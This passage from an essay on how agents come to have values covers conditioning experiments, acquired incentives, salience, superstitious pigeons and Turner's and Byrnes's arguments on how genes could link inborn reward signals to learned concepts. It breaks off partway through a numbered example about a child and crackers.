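Like operant learning, the rule doesn't require the animal to have any utilities in advance. V can start at zero for every sight and sound, as long as something such as an innate affect or a bodily set point supplies R.

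### Whether the bell becomes an end

A dog that salivates at a bell might not want to hear it, or might want to hear it only as a means to food. Rigoli distinguishes ends from means by the numbers an agent uses when it decides. An end has a positive or negative number of its own. Something that is only a means has a number of zero and matters because of what it leads to. A thing can be both an end and a means, as running is for someone who enjoys it and also does it for her health.

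In the standard test of whether an animal will work for a cue, psychologists let a rat learn that a light comes before food, then give it a lever that turns on the light but brings no food. Rats press the lever repeatedly, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. This doesn't settle whether the light has become an end in itself, because the rats may be hoping for food.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) used a devaluation test on rats in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. As Rigoli describes it, the rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. When the rats were later able to press a lever that produced the cue alone, they still worked for it.

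Suppose a rat expects sugar water after 90% of the cues. If the cue is only a means, its value is 0.9 times the current value of sugar water to the rat. If sickness changes that value from 1 to −1, the cue's value should fall from 0.9 to −0.9, and the rat should avoid the lever. But if the rat has stored a separate value of 0.83 for the cue, making the sugar water repellent doesn't change it. The rats' behavior fits a stored value, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an acquired incentive.

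A 1980 experiment by Robert Rescorla suggests that responses to cues further removed from food depend even less on the food's value. His animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light, with no food in this second stage. After he made the food worthless to them, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli infers that the light was both a means and an end, while the tone was only an end.

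The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain how the tone gained value, because no food followed it and R was therefore zero. In temporal difference learning, a later method, the animal learns from the value of the next cue as well as from the reward. If the light is worth 0.83, the first pairing gives the tone 0.3 × 0.83, or about 0.25. But the light loses value whenever no food follows it, so the tone peaks at about 0.37 after three pairings and then declines along with the light. On this account, value can spread from one cue to another, but it weakens as it does.

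The evidence that the tone became an end is weaker than Rigoli suggests, because Rescorla measured a reaction to the tone, and an animal can react to a sound it wouldn't work to hear. Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether animals will work for a second-order cue after devaluation. With first-order cues such as the light, Parkinson's rats worked for one after devaluation, but Rescorla's animals stopped reacting to one. Perhaps working for a cue and reacting to it depend on different values. In the salt experiment, the rats' reaction to the lever didn't depend only on a stored value either.

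Long training doesn't seem to turn a cue into a pure end either. Holland found that even after extended training, rats' response to a food signal depended on the value of the food. K. A. Burke and colleagues reported in 2008 that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, impaired rats' pursuit of a cue as a means to food but not their pursuit of the cue for its own sake. This supports Rigoli's view that a single cue can have both kinds of value.

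Rigoli suggests that acquired ends make planning easier, which could explain why evolution would let animals value a light that brings nothing. An animal that can take three actions at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences to consider. If it values something halfway for its own sake, it can consider 243 ways of getting there and later 243 ways of going on, for a total of 486. However, it will sometimes pursue the halfway point even when doing so no longer leads anywhere, as Parkinson's rats did. A subgoal that stayed a means would save just as much planning, so the explanation works only if remembering what each subgoal is for takes effort too.

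These experiments also complicate the claim that operant learning spreads utility weights to new things. In Parkinson's experiment, the cue got its value from classical conditioning, before the rats had a lever to press. Operant learning then made them press it. In ordinary life the two kinds of learning usually happen together. A child works hard, passes an exam, and gets a cake from her parents. The cake strengthens her tendency to work hard, and passing gains value too because it came just before the cake. Eventually she may want to pass exams even when no cake follows.

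Money and praise presumably gain value in a similar way. B. F. Skinner thought they become especially valuable because they come before many different rewards, but Rigoli says experiments have given this idea modest support at best. His own suggestion, which nobody has tested systematically, is that a cue gains more value if it predicts a reward in many different settings, as money does for someone who shops in several markets.

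### Four kinds of acquired incentive

Rigoli distinguishes four kinds of acquired incentive, because a cue can signal that something good or something bad will happen, or that it won't.

- **A cue for an innate reward becomes a reward.** Parkinson's rats are the clearest example.
- **A cue for an innate punishment becomes a punishment.** Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue for electric shock. In a gambling task, people avoided options whose winnings appeared together with a cue they had learned to associate with punishment.
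- **A cue that an expected punishment won't come becomes a reward.** Animals prefer options that produce such a safety signal. But researchers haven't established whether the animals want the signal itself or just the safety.
- **A cue that an expected reward won't come becomes a punishment.** The main evidence is a 2018 experiment in which pigeons chose between a stimulus that had gone with food and a combination of such a stimulus with one that had gone with no food. They preferred the food stimulus alone.

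The evidence for the last two is thin. The pigeons may have disliked the no-food stimulus, as Rigoli suggests, or they may have taken the combination as a less reliable sign of food, which wouldn't require them to dislike anything.

Rigoli suggests that a single principle could explain all four. A cue gains value when the outcome is better than the animal expected and loses value when it is worse. In the full Rescorla-Wagner rule, the animal's expectation is the total value of all the cues present. Suppose a rat has often received shocks in a certain cage, giving the cage a value of −0.8. A new light comes on and no shock follows. The outcome, 0, is 0.8 better than the rat expected, so with a learning rate of 0.3 the light gains 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, although nothing good has happened. If the cage instead has a value of 0.8 because the rat has often been fed there, and no food follows the new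 light, the light's value falls to −0.24.

So even the absence of something can create a new end. This could explain why someone who grew up in a violent home might come to value quiet for its own sake.

### Food on a full stomach

Learning also affects how much animals value things they want by nature. In a 1992 experiment, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were full. The full rats pressed as often as hungry ones when the lever delivered nothing, but stopped after a few tries when it delivered food.

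Balleine's rats had eaten this food only when hungry, so they valued it as hungry rats would until they tasted it on a full stomach and learned that it was worth less. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward from a meal changes as soon as the animal is full. Balleine's rats suggest that the value an animal uses to decide whether to press a lever may not change until the animal has experienced the new reward, so reward and utility can differ even in a rat.

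The rats in the salt experiment, by contrast, approached the salt lever before they had ever tasted salt while deficient. One likely reason for the difference is the distance to the reward. Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to the food container and push open a flap. The full rats pressed the lever freely but seldom opened the flap. Hungry rats that had learned the task while well fed pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The nearer an action was to the food, the more it depended on what the rat's body needed at the time. The smell of food behind the flap may have contributed, but distance seems to matter as well.

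If this is right, an animal's first utility function doesn't contain values for every bodily state. It includes the innate affects, but for actions several steps away from food, the animal has to learn what the food will be worth once obtained.

### Ends learned from other people

A child who had to discover every new end through her own rewards and punishments would learn slowly. Part of Hitchcock's complaint that Pollock's agent never talks with others is that it has no faster way to learn new ends. Other people can speed up a child's learning by rewarding and punishing her, as with the cake, but this is still ordinary conditioning. It is a separate question whether a child can acquire an end just by watching someone else pursue it.

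Much of what children learn by watching others is how to achieve ends they already have. In 1963 Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll. Compared with children who saw no film, those who saw the attacker rewarded were later more aggressive toward the doll, and those who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. Rigoli says the simplest explanation is that the children learned what attacking the doll leads to. They already wanted rewards and didn't want punishments.

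In an earlier experiment, however, Bandura's group found that children copied an attack on a doll even when the attacker wasn't rewarded. Some psychologists think people copy movements automatically. Others think children imitate to bond with the person they are watching. Rigoli replies that automatic copying can't explain why children sometimes adapt their actions to achieve the same result by other means. He adds that the children in Bandura's experiment imitated the attack later, in a setting with no obvious social reward. He proposes that people can infer someone else's goal and adopt it as an end of their own, which he calls imitative incentive learning.

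The evidence for it is limited. In experiments on "goal contagion", reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. In another study, people's choices between small early payments and larger later ones became more like a partner's after they had chosen on the partner's behalf. But they learned from the partner's responses whether they had chosen well, and this approval could have acted as a reward. In a third study, people came to favor a symbol after watching someone else choose it, but the symbols led to money, so they may only have concluded that that symbol paid better.

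Rigoli considers a 2008 experiment by R. Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek, and others like it, the best evidence so far. Children aged three to five first earned a plastic disc for each correct answer on a task. The discs didn't improve their performance, so they apparently had no value. The children then watched other children receive discs but couldn't see what those children did to earn them. When they could again earn discs for correct answers, the discs improved their performance, even though discs had never come with anything else they wanted.

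Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the children wanted it as a means. A four-year-old who sees other children getting something may want one to be like them or to avoid being left out. She may also suspect that discs are useful. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could let the children learn that their friends had stopped caring about discs, then see whether the children still worked to get discs.

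Even if imitation creates ends, it can't be the source of all of them. A child can copy her parents' ends only if they have some, and although they may have copied theirs from their own parents, somebody must have acquired an end in another way. The child also has to be disposed to treat other people's ends as worth adopting, which is something like an innate weight. Rigoli also doubts that verbal instruction is a separate source. A child told to value something may want it because obeying brings approval, or because she can tell that the speaker wants it.

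### Habit or utility

Critics of Rigoli's account could object that a stored value is only a habit. Animals often keep doing things that no longer get them anything they want, and it would be strange to call every such action the pursuit of an end.

*Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* reports that rats trained to choose between a lever for saccharin and a lever for cocaine mostly chose saccharin. The researchers then made some of the rats sick after they drank saccharin, until their intake fell from about 27 milliliters to about 4. In a test where neither lever delivered anything, these rats still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, just like rats that hadn't been made sick. They hardly drank saccharin any more, so their preference for its lever seems to have been a habit.

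Parkinson's rats, by contrast, got the lever only after the sugar water had been devalued. They had to learn to press it, and the cue strengthened this new action, so an old habit of pressing the lever can't explain the result.

The objection also has a more technical version. Theories of reinforcement learning distinguish values that an agent calculates by thinking through consequences from cached values, which it has stored from past experience. On the usual definitions, the reward function used in planning assigns a value to each outcome and doesn't include cached values. Rigoli replies that this is too strict. If an agent can learn new ends, some learning process has to attach value to an outcome itself, separately from what the outcome leads to, and a cached value is this kind of value. He thinks the agent first stores a value for a cue through classical conditioning, then treats this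 value as the cue's worth when it makes decisions.

This answers the objection about definitions but leaves open why the rats pressed the lever. They might have expected the cue and wanted it. Or the cue might have acted as a reward each time it appeared, strengthening the last thing the rat did, without the rat ever looking forward to it. Only in the first case would the rat have assigned the cue a utility in the full sense. To find out, an experimenter could train rats to press for a cue, pair the cue with shocks in another cage, and then return the rats to the lever. If they wanted the cue, they should press less from the start. If the cue had merely strengthened their pressing, they should press as before until they saw it again.

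The difference may not matter much for the bootstrapping problem. A stored value that leads a rat to take up a new action already functions partly as a utility, even if the rat can't use it to plan.

### What extinction removes

If the bell keeps ringing and no food comes, the dog gradually stops salivating, which is called extinction. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, R is now zero, so each ring removes 30% of the bell's value. Starting from 0.83, the value falls to 0.58, 0.41, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.14. After enough rings, the dog should be almost as it was before it first heard the bell.

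Real animals don't go back to that state. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one cage can start responding again when it meets the cue in a different cage, an effect called renewal. The response can also return after some time, with no obvious change in the surroundings. Extinction therefore seems to leave much of the original learning intact while teaching the animal that the cue means nothing in that place or for the time being. The rule can't represent this because it stores only one number for the bell.

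Acquired incentives can undergo extinction too. Animals eventually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with an innate reward, though Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether they would start again in a new place. Acquired ends seem less durable than innate ones. Rats kept working for saccharin although it never gave them any calories, whereas animals stop pressing for a light that has lost its connection with food.

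But an acquired end can outlast the one it came from. In another experiment described by Rigoli, rats learned to fear a cue that came before a shock, and then a second cue that came before the first. The researchers then presented the first cue without shocks until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second cue. Similarly, someone might get over a fear of dogs but still feel uneasy on the street where one used to bark at her.

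Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire their moral values mainly in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults, and takes this as a hint that acquired incentives form early and then resist change. But most adults go on living among people who approve of the values they grew up with, so those values may seldom face the conditions that produce extinction.

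## Salience in place of probability

A newborn that wants things still can't calculate expected utilities, because it has no considered probabilities, meaning probabilities reached by weighing evidence. A baby who remembers that crying brought milk on eight of the last ten occasions has evidence to weigh, but a baby crying for the first time has no such memories.

Treating every result as equally likely wouldn't solve the problem. If she distinguishes only milk and no milk, milk gets a probability of 1/2. If she also distinguishes being picked up without being fed, milk gets 1/3, although her chances of being fed haven't changed. She would also need a list of possible results, which a newborn probably can't make.

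The proposal is that attention takes the place of probability, both when the agent learns and when it chooses. The agent can notice something without estimating how likely it is.

### Different meanings of "salience"

The salience of a cue is how noticeable it is, which affects the learning rate in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Incentive salience is Kent Berridge's term for the pull that makes an animal approach a cue and work for it. He also calls it "wanting", with quotation marks because it needn't involve a conscious desire. When the rats in the salt experiment became short of sodium, the salt lever suddenly attracted them, although it was no brighter or louder than before. Incentive salience is therefore closer to a utility than to a probability.

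The salience of an outcome is how much one possible result stands out when an agent compares its options. A nervous flyer may think mostly about a crash even though she knows that crashes are rare. This is the sense in which salience might stand in for probability. (Dietrich and List's motivational salience is different again, because it determines which properties of an option matter.)

### Which event gets the credit

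In the minute before she is fed, a baby may cry, kick, hear footsteps and see a lamp. To learn how often one of these events leads to milk, she first has to connect it with the milk, and how salient each event is affects which one she connects.

Suppose a loud tone and a dim light always come together before food, with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1. In the full Rescorla-Wagner rule, both cues gain value from the same prediction error. After one pairing, the tone is worth 0.4 and the light 0.1. The remaining error is 0.5, so after the second pairing they are worth 0.6 and 0.15, and they eventually approach 0.8 and 0.2. The light would have approached 1 on its own, and psychologists call this loss of value to a stronger cue overshadowing. The light came before food as often as the tone did, so the difference in their values reflects salience, not probability.

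According to the rule, the light should stay at 0.2 however long training continues. But Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) report that overshadowing diminished with longer training in experiments on animals that learned to stop licking when a warning cue appeared. It also diminished when the cues lasted longer or predicted the outcome only weakly. A noticeable cue may therefore have its biggest advantage early in learning.

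An animal may also learn little about a cue because it already has a good predictor. Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* describes experiments in which rats received combinations of signals before an electric shock. If a rat first learns that a noise comes before the shock, and a light is then added to the noise, it learns less about the light than a rat that has only experienced the two together, an effect called blocking. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the noise already predicts the whole shock, so no error remains and the light's associative strength stays at zero. If the shock becomes stronger when the light first appears, animals do learn about the light, according to *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem produced by a surprising reduction*. The rule gives this result too. If the shock goes from 1 to 1.5 and the light's learning rate is 0.3, the light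 gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Blocking is less clearly related to salience. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two families of theories. In one, which includes Kamin's own theory, the rat learns nothing more from a shock it already expects. In the other, the light becomes harder to learn about, for instance because the rat stops attending to it. Blocking is an effect of attention to cues only if a theory of the second kind is right.

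Blocking is also harder to produce than textbooks suggest. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, report 15 failures to find it in rodents, using procedures much like those of published studies. Soto replied that current theory predicts blocking only when the two cues, such as a noise and a light, belong to different senses. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* acknowledges that ten of the experiments used cues from the same sense, which leaves five failures that Soto's argument does not cover.

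In people, blocking may come from reasoning. Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite (2022), in *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning*, describe the argument that someone who knows a first cue produces the outcome learns nothing about a second cue by seeing the two together. For example, if peanuts always give a man a rash, a rash after peanuts and shrimp tells him nothing about shrimp. A newborn could not reason about causes this way, so overshadowing is the better example of salience taking the place of a considered probability.

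### Taste with sickness, light with shock

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. They then made some of the rats sick, with lithium or radiation, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been sick avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

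How readily the rats learned about a cue depended on what followed it, so a fixed salience for each cue can't explain the results. If the taste had just been more noticeable, both groups should have avoided mainly the taste.

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the experiment had no control groups. Sickness might temporarily make rats wary of any new taste, and shock might make them wary of any new light or noise, without the rats having learned any association. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon wear off. Rats were wary of a new taste 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not after six hours.

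Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and immediately afterwards got either lithium, which made it sick, or a shock. The next day it got the other treatment, so every trained rat had experienced both. Four days later, the rats almost completely refused the taste if sickness had followed it and the light if shock had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the taste with shock or the light with sickness.

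Adult rats might have learned from experience that food can upset the stomach and lights can't. To test this, Gemberling and Domjan used one-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears were still closed, and replaced the light with the feel of cardboard. The pups learned to avoid the taste after sickness and the cardboard after shock, but not the reverse. They learned to avoid the taste only if the injection that made them sick came immediately after it, whereas adult rats can learn to avoid a taste that came hours before they got sick. Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen studies have tested all four combinations of cue and outcome, few for such a well-known effect, but the later ones had good controls.

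In the wild, a rat is more likely to get sick from something it has eaten than from something it has stepped on, and the pups learned as if they knew this. Their bias, like the monkeys' readiness to fear snakes, partly served as a prior probability, the credence an agent has before it sees any evidence. Natural selection has already narrowed the connections a starting agent is ready to learn, so the agent may depend less on whatever happens to catch its attention than the salience claim implies.

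### Pigeons fed by the clock

If a reward strengthens whatever an animal has just done, it should sometimes strengthen behavior that did not cause the reward. Skinner reported this in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed obvious rituals. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

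Skinner thought that each bird had happened to be doing something when the food appeared and had therefore done it more. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing when food next came, which strengthened the habit again. One bird learned to hop from side to side and made more than 10,000 hops after the food stopped before it mostly quit. The hop returned when Skinner resumed feeding the bird at fixed intervals. After he extinguished the hop again and restarted the feeding, the bird walked around the cage instead, as one would expect if the ritual had arisen by chance.

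In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure but recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons got free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. With practice, each bird settled into a routine. Soon after eating, when more food was unlikely, different birds did different things, such as turning or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, nearly all the birds pecked at the wall around the food opening.

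How the pecking developed is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were most often doing this when food arrived. By his account, it should have become their ritual, but they abruptly stopped and began pecking instead. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in any earlier session.

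Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that a hungry animal expecting food tends to do what its species does around food. Pigeons peck at food, so they peck when food is due. The behavior needn't be eating itself. Keller and Marian Breland had trained a chicken to stand on a platform for 15 seconds to get food, and it began scratching the ground while it waited. On this view, reward still selects among behaviors, but the animal's nature and surroundings determine which behaviors it produces.

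Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still listed these as the two main explanations of the pigeons' behavior. Skinner stood by what he had seen, saying in a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated the experiment many times, often in front of an audience. He was probably right that the rituals occur. Staddon and Simmelhag also saw jumping and vigorous wing flapping, especially early in training, but mostly when food wasn't due. Skinner may sometimes have been watching this behavior, which accidental reward doesn't explain well because food rarely followed it.

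Staddon and Simmelhag's birds also kept track of when food was likely. On the irregular schedule, food could come 13 or 21 seconds after the last feeding, but never in between. Two of the birds pecked slightly less from about the 12th second to the 17th. A pigeon's behavior can follow probabilities quite closely, even though the pigeon presumably doesn't calculate them.

### Salience in choice

So far salience has affected what an agent learns. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, model how it affects a choice between two options. For each way things could turn out, they compare what one option would pay with what the other would. An outcome is more salient when the two payoffs are far apart, and a given difference stands out less when both payoffs are large. One formula with these properties is

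salience = |x − y| ÷ (|x| + |y| + θ),

where x and y are the two payoffs and θ is a positive number.

The agent ranks the outcomes by salience. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, once for every place that outcome ranks below the most salient one. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent uses these decision weights instead of the probabilities to calculate how much an option is worth. If d is 1, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility.

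Suppose an action brings food worth 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8, and the alternative is to do nothing and get nothing. The two options differ only if the food comes, so food is the more salient outcome. With d = 1/3, the calculation is:

- food keeps its full probability, 0.2
- nothing is discounted to 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27
- these add up to 0.47, so the decision weight on food is 0.2 ÷ 0.47 = 0.43

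The action is now worth 4.3 to the agent instead of 2. If trying for the food takes effort, the agent will accept effort with a disutility of up to 4.3, more than twice what it would accept if it went by the odds.

The weight can also fall below the probability. Suppose the alternative is a crumb worth 1 that the agent is certain to get, and θ is 0.1. The salience of getting the food is 9 ÷ 11.1 = 0.81, and the salience of getting nothing is 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91. Getting nothing is more salient, so the agent discounts the food, and its 20% chance gets a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.43 beside the other alternative. The action is then worth only 0.8, so the agent takes the crumb.

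The model explains the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about adults' choices. Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and most people then prefer the $2,500 gamble. The two preferences together violate expected utility theory, because the part removed was the same in both options. In the salience model, the chance of getting nothing stands out when the alternative is a certain $2,400, but the larger prize stands out when both options will probably pay nothing.

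Bordalo and colleagues built this model for people choosing between lotteries, and they don't propose applying it to an agent's first utility function. One difficulty with doing so is that the model assumes objective, known probabilities, while the odds an infant faces are nearly always unclear. The model also requires a value for each payoff to determine which one stands out, so the agent must already have some utilities. That is less of a problem if innate affects supply them. The model also leaves out other influences on salience, such as past experience and how the options are presented. For a baby, a bottle in plain sight may well stand out more than a better meal in the next room.

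### Replacement or bias

Probability still matters in this model. The table gives the decision weight on food when it is the more salient of two outcomes. The row for equal counting adapts the model to an agent that has no idea of the odds and starts by giving each outcome a probability of 1/2.

| How the agent weights outcomes | Food comes 2% of the time | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability alone (d = 1) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
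| Salience with known odds (d = 1/3) | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Equal counting, then salience (d = 1/3) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only the most salient outcome counts (d = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the agent knows the odds and d = 1/3, salience biases its view of the probabilities and exaggerates small ones the most. Salience replaces probability only in the last two rows, where the weight stays the same however often the food actually comes. Salience can therefore stand in for considered probabilities in a newborn only if the newborn is something like the agents in those rows.

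Infants don't use salience in place of probability for long, because they are good at picking up frequencies. In 1996 Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds two minutes of made-up speech with no pauses between the words. Within a word, the same syllable always came next, but any of several syllables could follow the end of a word. The infants later listened longer to sequences that weren't words in this language, so they had learned which syllables went together. In 2008 Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia showed eight-month-olds someone drawing balls from a box. When the box turned out to contain mostly balls of one color, the infants looked longer if the sample had been mostly the other color.

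Both experiments measured attention, so they don't show that infants use frequencies when they choose what to do. Infants could also have learned to notice frequencies by eight months. But newborns may be sensitive to something similar, since the babies in Spence's account got upset when their sucking no longer controlled a voice.

Learned values also reflect frequencies, as with the bell that brought food half the time. If an action brings food worth 1 on one try in five, its value eventually averages 0.2, whether the learning rate is high or low. But if the first try succeeds, the value after that try equals the learning rate, which might be 0.3 for a faint cue and 0.8 for a striking one. Salience therefore matters a lot after one experience but much less after fifty, at least when no other cue competes for the credit.

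Salience could plausibly replace probability in an agent's first few choices of a given kind. After that, it looks more like a bias. Experience reduces this bias but may not remove it, since adults who know the odds still show it in the Allais paradox.

Experience can correct a first impression only if the agent keeps having similar experiences. A child who gets nothing from a promising cupboard will soon stop opening it. But if a dog bites her the first time she meets one, she may avoid dogs and never find out how rarely they bite.

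## How inborn signals become attached to learned concepts

A child who avoids dogs after one bite was born disliking pain, but she had to learn what a dog is. Somehow the inborn reaction became connected to the learned concept. An inborn liking for sugar is easier to explain, because the nerves from the tongue run to much the same place in every infant, and genes can determine what happens there. The concept of a dog has no such fixed place. A concept like "my physical well-being" is even harder to explain, because no single nerve signals well-being.

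The experiments on hungry and thirsty animals supported an inborn weight on bodily signals, but not on the thought of being well. Many adults want to be well, so something must connect the signals to that thought.

### Turner's argument about the genome

The AI researcher Alex Turner set out the difficulty in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He imagines a designer who wants an AI to value trees and would like to write a utility function that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are. But the AI will form its concept of a tree during training, and the designer can't tell beforehand which circuits will hold it or in what form, so the designer doesn't know where the function should find that number.

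Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to a concept like death. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably starts with random connections, and people's concepts form there as they learn. Even the area that processes language varies from person to person. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that makes a person afraid whenever she thinks about death.

He accepts that genes influence the whole brain, including how it learns and which sensations it treats as rewards. Genes could also connect a detector for cute faces to the cells of the retina, which are in predictable places. He doubts that they could build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about her family, about cheating on her partner or about another person's higher status.

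Concepts might form in predictable places if everyone learns to see edges first, then shapes, then people, and each stage develops near the one before. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss that concept in their brains, yet blind people care about others. So either no such circuit exists or it isn't the reason people care about each other.

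This is a good argument against a fixed location, but it doesn't rule out every other way of finding a concept. In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes have access to several such concepts at between 3% and 8%. He raised it to 30% in 2024, after researchers found a way to make artificial networks learn particular things in a chosen region.

### Finding a concept without its address

Imprinting is one way around the problem. A newly hatched chick follows a large thing moving nearby, which is usually its mother. While following her, it learns what she looks like, and from then on it follows only her. One of Turner's commenters calls this proxy matching, because a crude inborn detector stands in for the concept until the animal has learned it. The method can fail, since the chick may follow a person who is nearby at the right time.

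Turner replies that a large moving shape was never inaccessible, because the eyes detect it directly. He couldn't think of a similar cue for being cheated that would explain why people care so much about punishing cheaters. Proxy matching seems to work where a visible or audible cue reliably accompanies its target at the right age, and cheaters try to avoid giving such cues.

Another commenter suggested that genes could specify a concept by examples. They might in effect store ten rough pictures of trees, and the brain could later find the cell that responds most strongly to all ten. Death could be whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner objected that many of these clues are concepts the brain would also have to find. A critic in the same discussion added that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't just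 a long sleep. If the fear were inborn, it should appear as soon as a child understood what death is. People would also hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, although evolution can't have prepared them for that. They would hate it because they can see what they would lose, and the same reasoning could explain most of the fear of death.

For physical well-being, the most important explanation starts with the body. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that kept them fed and away from danger. On this view, evolution connected the newer parts of the brain to these circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The newer parts learn to predict bodily signals, so any concept that helps predict a signal becomes connected to it. For example, when someone sees a stranger with a knife, the older circuits make his heart race. His brain has learned to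 associate armed strangers with this reaction, and he plans to avoid them.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that they reach abstract concepts. The two sides seem closer than they sound. No gene has to specify the concept of an armed stranger, because the concept becomes connected to fear when it predicts fear. The commenter who proposed this wasn't sure whether it counts as direct or indirect access. This explanation works well for hunger and danger, but Turner found it less clear how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to explain.

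*The heritability of human values* criticizes Turner's view from the standpoint of behavior genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. Twin studies suggest that genes explain some of the differences in people's biases. But a trait can be heritable without anything in the genome representing its content. Turner's example is mathematical ability, which genes might affect by helping some parts of the brain learn better.

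A reply to *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Humans have about 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion connections between brain cells. These are rough guesses, but they make it hard to believe that genes specify most adult desires one by one.

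### Why a value needs an object

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that evolved motives require at least some innate concepts. They begin with Hume's point that facts alone don't imply what ought to be. A parent treats a baby as something to care for, a predator treats it as food, a parasite treats it as a home, and some other animal treats it as an obstacle. All four could receive the same sights and sounds, so an animal can't learn from its senses alone what the baby is worth. Some valuations must be inborn, or the animal could never begin to value anything.

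This supports the claim that innate affects set the first weights, but Tooby and his colleagues think an animal needs many of these weights. They ask the reader to imagine choosing foods for their kindness and friends for their flavor. Foods and friends have to be judged by different standards. They say the same of parenting, disease, predators and incest, and think there are scores more such areas. The experiments on newborns and untrained animals supported only about ten weights, though tests on newborns can't detect preferences that first appear at puberty.

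Natural selection can't make monkeys prefer to keep away from snakes unless something in a monkey's brain distinguishes snakes from other things. Tooby and colleagues say a system for avoiding snakes would need one part that recognizes a snake by its shape and movement, another that registers how far away it is, and a rule that makes the monkey feel worse the closer the snake is. The monkey doesn't have to imagine being bitten. The researchers count the part that recognizes snakes as a concept of a snake, although a very sketchy one.

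They also say that such a concept can be minimal, because genes need to specify only the simplest cue that reliably picks out the right thing, and the animal can build a richer concept around it. Sexual attraction might in principle start from a single cue that distinguishes males from females. This partly answers Turner, who already accepts inborn detectors connected to the eyes. For snakes, the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the detector a concept. The disagreement is more serious over a partner's infidelity, which Tooby and his colleagues include among the things people are built to find bad. Perhaps a chain of cues could work, with attraction to one person making someone sensitive to that person's smiles and glances at others. But nobody in the discussion of Turner's essay showed that such a chain would be reliable enough.

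A 1965 study found that children in American cities rarely fear cars, stoves or stairs, but often fear snakes, spiders and the dark. If children learned all their fears from what hurts people around them, we would expect the opposite. However, these children had probably heard frightening stories about snakes, and they had also enjoyed many car rides.

One commenter on Turner's essay described a simpler theory, in which people inherit only a tendency to notice snake-like shapes. They would then notice snakes more often when something frightened them, and so learn to fear snakes more easily. Cook and Mineka's experiment is evidence against this, because their monkeys learned about flowers roughly as quickly as about snakes when working for food. But the experiment only partly supports Tooby and his colleagues, because the monkeys inherited a readiness to fear snakes rather than the fear itself.

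The argument also doesn't show that an agent needs an innate concept of everything it values. An agent can learn to associate dogs with pain without an innate concept of dogs. Innate detectors for sweetness, warmth and injury would be enough for it to start learning to value physical well-being, though none of them represents health.

### Byrnes's two-part model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, describes how such detectors could give value to concepts that no gene specifies. He divides the brain into a steering part and a learning part. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of inborn circuits that monitor the body and issue rewards. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds concepts from experience, and trained predictors connect it to the steering part.

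Take a child who has never eaten a cracker.

1. The learning part picks out patterns in what she sees and touches, and forms a concept of a cracker. She doesn't yet like or dislike crackers.
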